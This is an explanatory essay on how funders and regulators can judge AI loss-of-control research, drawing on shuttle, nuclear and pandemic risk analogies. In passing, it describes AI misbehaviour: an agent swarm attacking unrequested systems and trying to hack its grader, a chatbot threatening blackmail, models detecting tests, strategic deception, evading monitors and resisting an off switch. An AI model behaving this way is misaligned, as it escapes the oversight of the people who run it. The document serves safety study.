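# Judging progress on AI risks that have not yet happened

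## The dispute over how to judge AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it deals with harms that anyone can observe, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot or fraud using a cloned voice, but some of it deals with a harm that has not happened, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems more capable than today's.

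Research on preventing a loss of control over AI is hard to judge because no loss of control has occurred. Suppose a researcher applies for a grant and says that a new training method will help prevent one. If the funder asks how anyone could tell, the researcher cannot show that losses of control have become rarer. If ten years pass without one, the method may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. Funders, regulators, critics of the AI companies and researchers disagree about what would count as a fair answer, and they often use the same words to ask different questions.

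### The terms

A long-horizon AI risk is a possible severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's. For example, a country might let an AI system run its electricity grid. If the system began making decisions that the operators objected to, they might find that they could neither switch it off nor run the grid without it. Existing harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, wrongful arrests and unsafe advice.

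Experts disagree about where loss of control begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) uses the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Under that definition, a system could be out of control only briefly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that much of the literature never explains what control is. This disagreement makes it harder for a funder to judge whether there has been progress.

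Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. For example, a household assistant meant to save its owner money on groceries would be misaligned if it stopped ordering food instead of finding cheaper shops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two real cases of behaviour that nobody intended. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the other, an early chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you".

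Alignment and control are different. Uuk and colleagues explain that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also be able to control a misaligned one with enough safeguards. So a researcher can claim to reduce the risk without claiming to have improved the system's goals.

The last two terms, weak AI and strong AI, depend on the people doing the checking as well as on the machine. Weak AI is a system whose work people can still check and whose actions they can still overrule. A program that drafts an email for its user to read before sending is weak AI, even if it writes well. Strong AI is too capable for people to check or overrule reliably. An example would be a system that rewrites all of a firm's software every night in ways none of its engineers can follow. The firm could not easily overrule it if going back to the old methods would make the firm collapse within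 a week. (Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the separate claim that machines have minds.) One system may be weak at a task its users understand and strong at another. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, had this difference in mind when he said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman.

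### From a few theorists to the laboratories

The funder's question is fairly new, because for decades the field had few results and little money to account for. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the field's beginnings to speculation by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both groups worked mainly by theoretical argument. From 2012, neural networks began to succeed at one task after another, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide audience. The field then attracted more money and talented people, and technology companies began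 to study the problem. Researchers now had real systems to experiment on, and they built benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), partly to measure progress on safety.

Burden and colleagues still counted only hundreds of people in the field. By 2026 it had much more institutional backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government institutes and universities. Casper and Mindermann also report that AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Researchers at AI companies can study the most capable models before anyone else. But many of the people who judge whether a safety method works are now paid by the company that sells the model, which gives outsiders another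 reason to ask for proof.

### Three demands for evidence

People who ask AI safety researchers for evidence may want them to show that their research works, that the risk is real, or that the work deserves money that could go to reducing existing harms. Evidence for one of these claims may provide no support for the others.

A funder reviewing a grant application has to judge whether the research works, or risk losing money that could have paid for something else. Funders who reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute faced this problem early, when they had to judge theoretical work meant for machines that did not exist. Casper and Mindermann hope that their agenda can inform research funding, and a funder can use it to choose a topic. It is harder to tell afterwards whether the project reduced any risk or only produced papers on the right subject.

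Fellow researchers ask the same thing with their own working lives at stake, and they do not agree on the answer. Transformer describes several who have changed their minds or refused to:

- Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that current strategies will be enough.
- David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even on the assumption that alignment research makes no further progress.
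- Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says that basic methods for overseeing systems smarter than people have worked better than he expected. He also expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

These specialists have access to much the same published results, but they disagree, largely over how much a result from weak AI counts as evidence about strong AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a critic of the AI companies, said that they need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

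Regulators more often ask whether the risk is real. They have limited staff and can impose costs on whole industries, so acting on a risk that isn't real would be a mistake, but ignoring an irreversible danger would be a far worse one. The question is already practical in Europe. As Uuk and colleagues point out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Many people in AI policy still regard this risk as speculative and closer to science fiction, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*.

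The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions that would all have to hold for the risk to be real, so one alarming experiment is not enough to establish it. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, they would need a tendency to use those capabilities to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the access and opportunity to do damage. Experts who doubt the risk mostly deny that AI systems would have these capabilities or trust that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome.

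Uuk and colleagues made the most direct attempt to grade the evidence. They reviewed 19 recent experimental studies and eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to new machines. Three team members independently rated how well each study measured what it was supposed to measure, and they settled differences by majority vote. They concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability, so it does not show that the risk is small. The studies are also dated for such a fast-moving field, since they covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

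When a regulator asks whether situational awareness is a real risk, the answer depends on how strict a standard of evidence the regulator applies. Situational awareness is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including the fact that it is being tested. The February report treats it as established that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues rated the same property "weakly implausible", because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text and the best-designed study pointed the other way. The gap is due partly to the age of the models and partly to the scoring, since by their own account a more generous reading could have moved the verdict to "weakly plausible".

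The demand about priorities comes mainly from critics of the AI companies who speak for people AI systems already harm. Some make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction or loss of control draws effort away from those people. A researcher could meet both of the other demands and still fail this one if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. The comparison is hard because existing harms do not always need research money. For example, Casper and Mindermann judge the science on child safety and sexual abuse images comparatively mature. In their view, progress now depends mainly on common standards, adoption by companies, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Money for enforcement might reduce these harms more than another research grant would.

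The demands can also conflict. Catching a model deceiving its testers strengthens the case that the risk is real but does not yet show that anyone can reduce it. Success can also weaken the case for more funding. Garriga-Alonso left the field because he thought the methods were good enough. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try and could fall to 7% with international coordination and serious investment. A funder needs a claim like this about what additional effort would achieve before the third demand can be answered.

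### Why "long-horizon" no longer means decades

When the field was young, its researchers could expect a long wait for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the world. Burden and colleagues describe a forecasting method that gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2055. The method estimates what it would cost to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. Burden and colleagues themselves concluded in 2023 that "we only have decades", which they meant as a warning that time was short.

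Recent forecasts put artificial general intelligence, or AGI, much sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

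Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower threshold. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and superintelligence lies beyond that. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

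Both men helped to build one of the companies racing to produce AGI, so it seems wise to discount their forecasts somewhat. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same factor, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. This range is only a rough guide, since Todd's rule comes from much shorter predictions, but even its later end is two decades before 2055.

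None of these dates is a forecast for strong AI. A system could match human abilities and still produce work that people can check, as they check one another's. It could also exceed people's ability to check its work in a single field, such as software, well before it met anyone's definition of general intelligence. "Long-horizon" now describes the gap in capability between the systems researchers can test and the ones they worry about, and that gap may close quickly. A three-year grant awarded at the end of 2026 would, on Hassabis's forecast, run out at about the time AGI arrives. The funder has to judge the work by evidence that appears before the outcome is known.

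## What progress means before the harm has happened

Research makes progress on a long-horizon risk when it makes the harm less likely or less severe than it would have been without the research, even if the risk has grown since the year before. Suppose companies release far more capable AI systems, and the chance of losing control of AI within a decade rises from 5% to 10%. If it would have risen to 15% without a new monitoring method, the method has achieved a lot. Conversely, if companies ran short of money and slowed down, the risk might fall without any safety researcher deserving the credit.

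Research can also make a harm less severe. In a country whose electricity grid depends on an AI system, engineers might work out how to restart the grid by hand in two days instead of two months. The AI system would be just as likely to fail, but fewer people would die if it did.

The same comparison can cover a whole company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he helped to found Anthropic, which he now runs, in the belief that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. This test is demanding because it counts the harm the company does as well as the good. He writes that a company at the front of the field can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's publications made other companies' models safer while its products brought dangerous models a year closer, only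 the difference between the two effects would be progress. Amodei thinks his company's record supports the strategy, but he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and nobody can check it by observing a world without Anthropic.

Funders mostly see things other than the risk itself. They can count money, staff and computer chips, which measure activity, and they can count papers. They can also look at a proxy measure, which is something they can measure now in place of the quantity they care about, such as a model's score on a safety benchmark. All of these can go up while the risk stays the same. If twenty researchers publish thirty papers about a filter that raises a benchmark score from 80 to 95, but no company installs the filter, the researchers have not reduced the risk. An engineer who persuades one company to remove an AI system's access to its own training code may reduce the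 risk without publishing anything.

A progress standard is a rule stating what results would count as showing that research has reduced a risk. Anyone who proposes one has to explain why the thing they plan to measure should change when the risk changes.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is the simplest standard, but it can reveal little about the risk. The space shuttle shows this well because people inside NASA had estimated the danger, and investigators could later compare their estimates with what happened.

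NASA flew the shuttle 24 times without losing one. On 28 January 1986 the 25th flight, Challenger, broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He found, in an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

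A likelihood ratio measures how far 24 safe flights should have moved someone towards the managers' view. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the engineers were right, each flight had a 99% chance of returning safely, so the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%.

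| What happened | Probability if the risk was 1 in 100 | Probability if the risk was 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flights without a loss | 0.786 | 0.9998 | 1.27 in favour of the managers |
| A loss on the next flight | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 in favour of the engineers |

Someone who first thought the two estimates equally plausible should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after 24 safe flights. The loss of Challenger on the next flight should have left the same person almost certain that the engineers were closer. Even someone who had started at 100 to 1 in favour of the managers would have ended at about 8 to 1 in favour of the engineers. It would have taken about 230 safe flights in a row for the evidence to favour the managers' estimate by a factor of ten, and NASA flew the shuttle only 135 times in thirty years.

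The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned over those thirty years to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. The risk on the first flight was about 1 in 12, and it did not improve much over the first 25 flights. At 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about one in eight, so NASA had been moderately lucky.

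Space shuttle flights could become more dangerous even while every crew returned safely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then hit the spacecraft, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The shuttle kept returning safely for about four years before a piece of foam destroyed Columbia in 2003.

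No shuttle had been lost before Challenger, but on earlier flights hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment. Feynman thought they were misusing the term. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers did not design the beam to crack at all. He compared the officials' reasoning to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette and feeling safer about the next.

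Near misses like these, and failures of similar machines, are much better evidence than a count of disasters because they happen more often. Feynman reports that NASA's range safety officer looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman guessed that a mature design might fail on 1 flight in 50, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100, an estimate anyone could have made before Challenger flew.

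AI has had near misses too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own. Feynman made the same argument about the O-rings, and it seems right.

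Hamlin found that the risk of flying NASA's space shuttle came down in steps, mostly after engineers had learned from an accident what was wrong. By Benjamin and colleagues' figures, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia by about 35%. If people permanently lose control of AI, they will not get to redesign anything. The observation that would settle the argument by a factor of 1,000 would come too late for anyone to use, so people have to decide using observations that carry a factor of only 1.27.

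The absence of disasters with weak AI is even less evidence of safety than the 24 safe flights, which were at least flights of the shuttle itself. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition of the research agenda by Casper and Mindermann, cites a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. If so, there would have been no loss of control in those years whether the safety methods were excellent or worthless. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record provides no evidence about whether the methods work.

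Researchers can still learn from today's systems. Amodei says that slowing down to study the alignment of 2023's models would have felt like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but he calls current models a gold mine of insight. They are useful because researchers can run experiments on them, not because they have so far caused no catastrophe.

### Hazard rates and the proposals to pace AI

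A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 after a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The chance is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. Hazard rates are useful here because they can change from month to month, rising as AI systems become more capable and falling as researchers learn how to protect against them. Safety research makes progress when it lowers the hazard below what the same systems would otherwise have posed.

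In 2026 people began proposing laws that treat AI risk in this way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways for the US government to "pace" AI, which means controlling when companies may develop systems above a given level of capability:

- a temporary pause, in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish
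- a ban on using a model for AI research until it is, for example, nine months old
- a cap on risk, for example a 1% chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe, with independent assessors judging whether it complies.

Most of these rules govern activity, which an inspector can check. The AI Futures Project calls them "imperfect proxies" for the real goal, lowering the risk, and considers the cap the best option if governments can make it work. But nobody can measure a hazard rate directly. A company at the 1% cap would get through a year without a catastrophe 89% of the time, and a company at twice the cap would do so 78% of the time. A regulator who watched only for catastrophes could hardly tell the two companies apart. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says assessors would have to look ahead because evaluation after the event fails when a single failure is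 irreversible.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether capping the monthly hazard from AI is compatible with staying ahead of a rival country. The paper models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats the best human experts at nearly every mental task. A regulator promises to keep each month's hazard under a ceiling and to have each new level of capability arrive by a deadline. Whether it can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of research provides.

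The calculation goes as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. (A rate can be above 1. If this one lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 94%.) The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the unprotected hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Safety research has to divide the hazard by 57. That takes about 5.8 halvings, since halving something 5.8 times leaves about a fifty-seventh of it.
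3. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. All 5.8 would take 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay. That makes 30 months in all.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule of any kind can keep both promises.

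At half the assumed productivity, for example, the research would take more than 34 months and the regulator would have only 30. Passing the test is not enough, because a company that spends all 30 months on safety research never builds the final model. In the one working plan Gan found, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has so many more chips that each stage of development needs only an eighth of them instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. This plan needs a productivity of at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

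The two promises also allow more danger than they seem to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, it would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time, but the chance is still 8% when productivity is 0.69.

All of these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan states nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan started from an example by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40%. Gan treated the regulation as a year-long pause at the start, with 5% of computing power going to safety research, and calculated that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce that drop. This "fitted" value comes from a guess about how well safety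 research will work, so it cannot also be evidence that the research works that well. The AI Futures Project offered its numbers "for the sake of example", and Gan states that the inputs are judgements.

The starting guess also changes how large any progress looks. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), tested a policy of moving computing power from customers to safety research early on. The policy cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. It roughly halved the total hazard in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe fell by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10%, and from that starting point the drop would be smaller still. It therefore makes more sense to judge a safety project by the proportion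 of the hazard it removes.

People who know the field well disagree widely about how productive alignment research is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Gan's model identifies what they would need to measure, which is how much a month of research lowers the hazard and how much of that benefit survives when models become stronger, but it cannot show which of them is right. If half the knowledge became useless as capability rose over the period, Gan's workable plan would need research to be more productive than the fitted value.

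Gan's model also shows why effort should not be confused with results. In the model, a company that raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 100% puts in twenty times as much but learns only 2.7 times as fast. That ratio is an assumption about diminishing returns, though a reasonable one. A slower pace can even do harm. If safety research achieved nothing, full compliance with rules that set minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would keep dangerous AI models in use for longer before reaching the end of the period.

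### How three other fields judge progress against rare disasters

Astronomers, nuclear engineers and public health experts have all had to show progress against disasters too rare to count. Each group counted something else, with very different results.

In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find, within ten years, at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An asteroid of that size could cause a worldwide disaster. The standard works because the asteroids already exist and astronomers can count them. Nobody has a complete list, but astronomers can estimate the total from how often a new search finds asteroids they already know. If a new telescope finds 100 large asteroids and 93 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete, provided that the new telescope is not biased towards the same bright objects as the old ones. In 2011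 astronomers using NASA's WISE space telescope estimated that there were about 980 large near-Earth asteroids, of which they knew 911, so NASA had met its goal, a little late. Congress later set a harder target, 90% of those above 140 metres by the end of 2020, and it was just as easy to see that NASA missed it by a long way.

Finding an asteroid reduces the risk of harm only if people can then deflect it or move out of its way. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. The number of asteroids found is still a very good proxy for progress, because astronomers can calculate a known asteroid's path decades ahead. AI safety researchers, however, have no fixed population to search, because developers keep building new systems. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

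Nuclear engineers cannot count meltdowns in advance, so they estimate the risk from smaller failures. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the chains of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures. If a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and an independent backup pump is just as reliable, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, predicted that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

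Benjamin and colleagues compared this forecast with the record. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one every 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the predicted rate. If the forecast had been right, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been only about 4%. The comparison is rough because two of the accidents happened outside the United States. The causes are more informative than the totals. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments contributed to the meltdown, and the study had not allowed for them. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that existing assessments did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast.

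So the method did well on the failures that engineers had thought of and badly on the rest. Similarly, the real risk to the shuttle just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin for unknown risks to any calculated risk. For a new system built carefully from familiar technology, the margin should be about as large as the calculated risk. For an organisation under extreme time pressure that is pushing a technology well beyond what it understands, the margin can be up to nine times the calculated risk. The second description fits the leading AI companies well, so if one of them calculated a 1% chance of losing control, it should plan for as much as 10%. The rule is only a guide, since most of the data behind it come from spaceflight.

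AI companies are some way from being able to use probabilistic risk assessment. Song and colleagues report that it is not yet common in AI, and that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. A company can already plant harmful actions in an AI agent's work and measure how often a monitoring program misses them. But it could not safely multiply the miss rates of two monitors to estimate how often both would miss an action, as an engineer does with the failure rates of two pumps, because a strong AI that found a way past one monitor might get past the other in the same way.

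In public health, experts tried scoring how well countries had prepared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on such things as their laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then had very bad pandemics, and more than a million Americans died. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues compared rich countries' scores with their early results in the pandemic and concluded that the index had not predicted how well they would respond.

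The case for the index is stronger than this suggests. A country with good laboratories detects more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparation can make its figures look worse. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and the disease mostly killed old people. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusted them for age. On that measure, countries with higher scores generally had lower death rates. Some of the team had worked on the index, which is a reason for some caution, but an independent researcher would have wanted the same corrections.

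Even after those corrections, the top score was a poor guide to what happened in the United States. The index mostly measured what countries had, and a country can have good laboratories and detailed plans without using them well. A large international study in *The Lancet* in 2022 found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another, but not where preparedness scores were higher.

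The index had also never included an estimate of how many fewer deaths a country scoring 80 should expect than one scoring 40. Critics and defenders could therefore each choose a measure of success after the deaths had happened, and they were still arguing three years later. Anyone who scores AI companies on safety could face the same problem, and reanalysing the data after a lasting loss of control would be pointless. They could avoid some of this by writing down in advance which near misses a high-scoring company should have less often, and by how much, so that others can check the score while the harm is still only a possibility.

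## When a demand for measurable results is fair

If a funder writes down a progress standard in advance, it will be harder to bend later, but it may still be unfair. A demand for measurable results is fair if the researchers could meet it, if success and failure would produce different results, if rival projects face the same demand, and if trying to meet it does not harm the work.

### Testing the four conditions

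Some impossible demands sound more reasonable than asking for proof that losses of control have become rarer. The essay *Is AI alignment on track?* (2023) points out that researchers have no benchmark for alignment and that their estimates of the chance of doom range from 0.1% to 99.9%, with no rigorous model behind any of them. It contrasts these researchers with the physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and worked out whether it could. The complaint about the estimates is accurate, but the physicists could put an upper limit on the heat from burning nitrogen and compare it with the heat the air would lose. Nobody has equations for how an AI system's goals change as it becomes more capable, so a funder who insisted on a similar calculation would mostly get invented numbers. The funder could fairly ask what a particular training method will do to a particular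 model, because researchers could find out in a few months.

Researchers can sometimes meet a demand for measurable results without making progress. Suppose a funder asks for a month without an incident from a program that monitors AI agents. If the agents attempt nothing harmful, a useless monitor passes as easily as an excellent one. The researchers could instead plant 100 harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. If a good monitor would catch about 90 and a poor one about 50, the count will show which kind they have built.

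A funder also has to treat rival projects alike. It would be unfair to make theorists prove that they had reduced the risk from AI but fund a conference on AI ethics because 400 people came to the last one. The funder could ask both projects for the best evidence they can collect with a tenth of their budget, even if they run different experiments. The theorists may still lose. A funder can fairly choose a charity that hands out mosquito nets over a gamble on AI theory, because the charity can estimate how many children it saves for a million dollars.

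Finally, a demand for measurable results can change the work being measured. Suppose a funder pays researchers for each flaw they find in a chatbot. In a week they could find a hundred slightly different ways to make it swear, but they might need a year to find out whether it hides its abilities from testers. Researchers who choose the first task will look far more productive. The funder could avoid this by paying for a year's work and then asking other specialists which of the flaws mattered.

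A demand that meets all four conditions can still require too much evidence or too little. Courts have rules about how much proof each kind of case needs, but funders have to decide for themselves.

### Karnofsky's demand for feedback

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known demand of this kind in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to give a machine far more intelligent than people "friendly" goals before anyone built one. Karnofsky declined to recommend it, and thought that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would.

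He had several objections, but his argument about evidence goes as follows:

1. Reasoning without feedback is unreliable.
2. Research on controlling superhuman AI gets no feedback from its final target.
3. The researchers therefore owe their donors intermediate tests.

Karnofsky wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", by which he meant trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting it. He imagined that the institute had designed a superhuman machine and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked a formal argument that its goals were friendly. He thought switching the machine on would still carry a more than 90% chance of disaster. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. By the institute's own reasoning, one small mistake would probably be enough to cause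 a disaster.

The institute could not run trials of a superhuman machine, so Karnofsky looked for other signs that its staff could do what they had set out to do, and found few. He suggested that they win the support of impressive people, or invent something harmless that outsiders would recognise as an achievement, preferably something they could sell. He also criticised the institute for lacking clear goals by which donors could judge it, and for losing $118,803 to theft in a year when its whole budget was $541,080.

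Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, agreed with much of this. In a comment beneath Karnofsky's essay, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a proper list of donors, monthly progress reports and several people watching its bank accounts. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined. He admitted that many of the improvements were described in *Nonprofits for Dummies* and had needed little money. The improvements gave donors better evidence about how well the staff ran an office, but not about whether the institute was right about AI.

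The institute accepted that it should test itself wherever quick feedback was possible. But it replied that developing products to sell would distract it from its main work, and that research looking thirty years ahead cannot get quick feedback from its results. This seems a good answer to the demand for products. A successful phone app would have answered Karnofsky's doubts about the staff's competence, but it would have taken up their time and shown almost nothing about whether their theory of friendly goals was right.

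### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky later came to doubt that reasoning without feedback is so unreliable. By 2016 he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had once thought feedback was necessary for doing much good, and now thought it was only very helpful. His staff had looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many had turned out close to the original plan with little feedback. He was also impressed by thinkers who had relied mainly on logic. Jeremy Bentham used simple arguments to defend equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people accepted either, and Svante Arrhenius worked on the greenhouse effect when he had few facts to go on.

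This evidence is weak, because people remember thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky thought this was only part of the explanation, since some of these people had been right about several unrelated subjects. But he had not kept good records of what he read, and he did not count the failures.

The 2012 dispute is a small test of reasoning without feedback. Karnofsky argued that advanced AI would probably work as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driver to choose one. The institute replied that companies would have strong economic reasons to build agents, which act on their own. Companies now sell agents, so the institute was right about this without any feedback. But Karnofsky also predicted that the institute's theory of friendly goals would most likely be irrelevant, and companies have built today's most capable systems without it. Through reasoning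 alone, the institute described the problem well but did not produce a solution that anyone used, although two predictions are limited evidence.

This research gets no feedback from its final target, but theorists can learn from their mistakes before then. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. People who first hear about dangerous AI often joke that they would want an off switch but would not like to be the one holding it. The joke becomes a research problem when someone asks how to design a machine that will not try to stop people from using the switch. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", in which the machine is designed to value being switched off as much as staying on. Yudkowsky and a colleague found that the first version failed completely. Yudkowsky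 still counted this as progress, because the next person to work on the problem would know where the difficulty was.

Finding a flaw in a design on paper is real feedback and requires few resources, but it works much better for rejecting ideas than for confirming them. If nobody finds a flaw in the next version, the design may be sound, or the reviewers may all have missed the same flaw. Researchers can now also experiment on real models, which the institute did not have in 2012.

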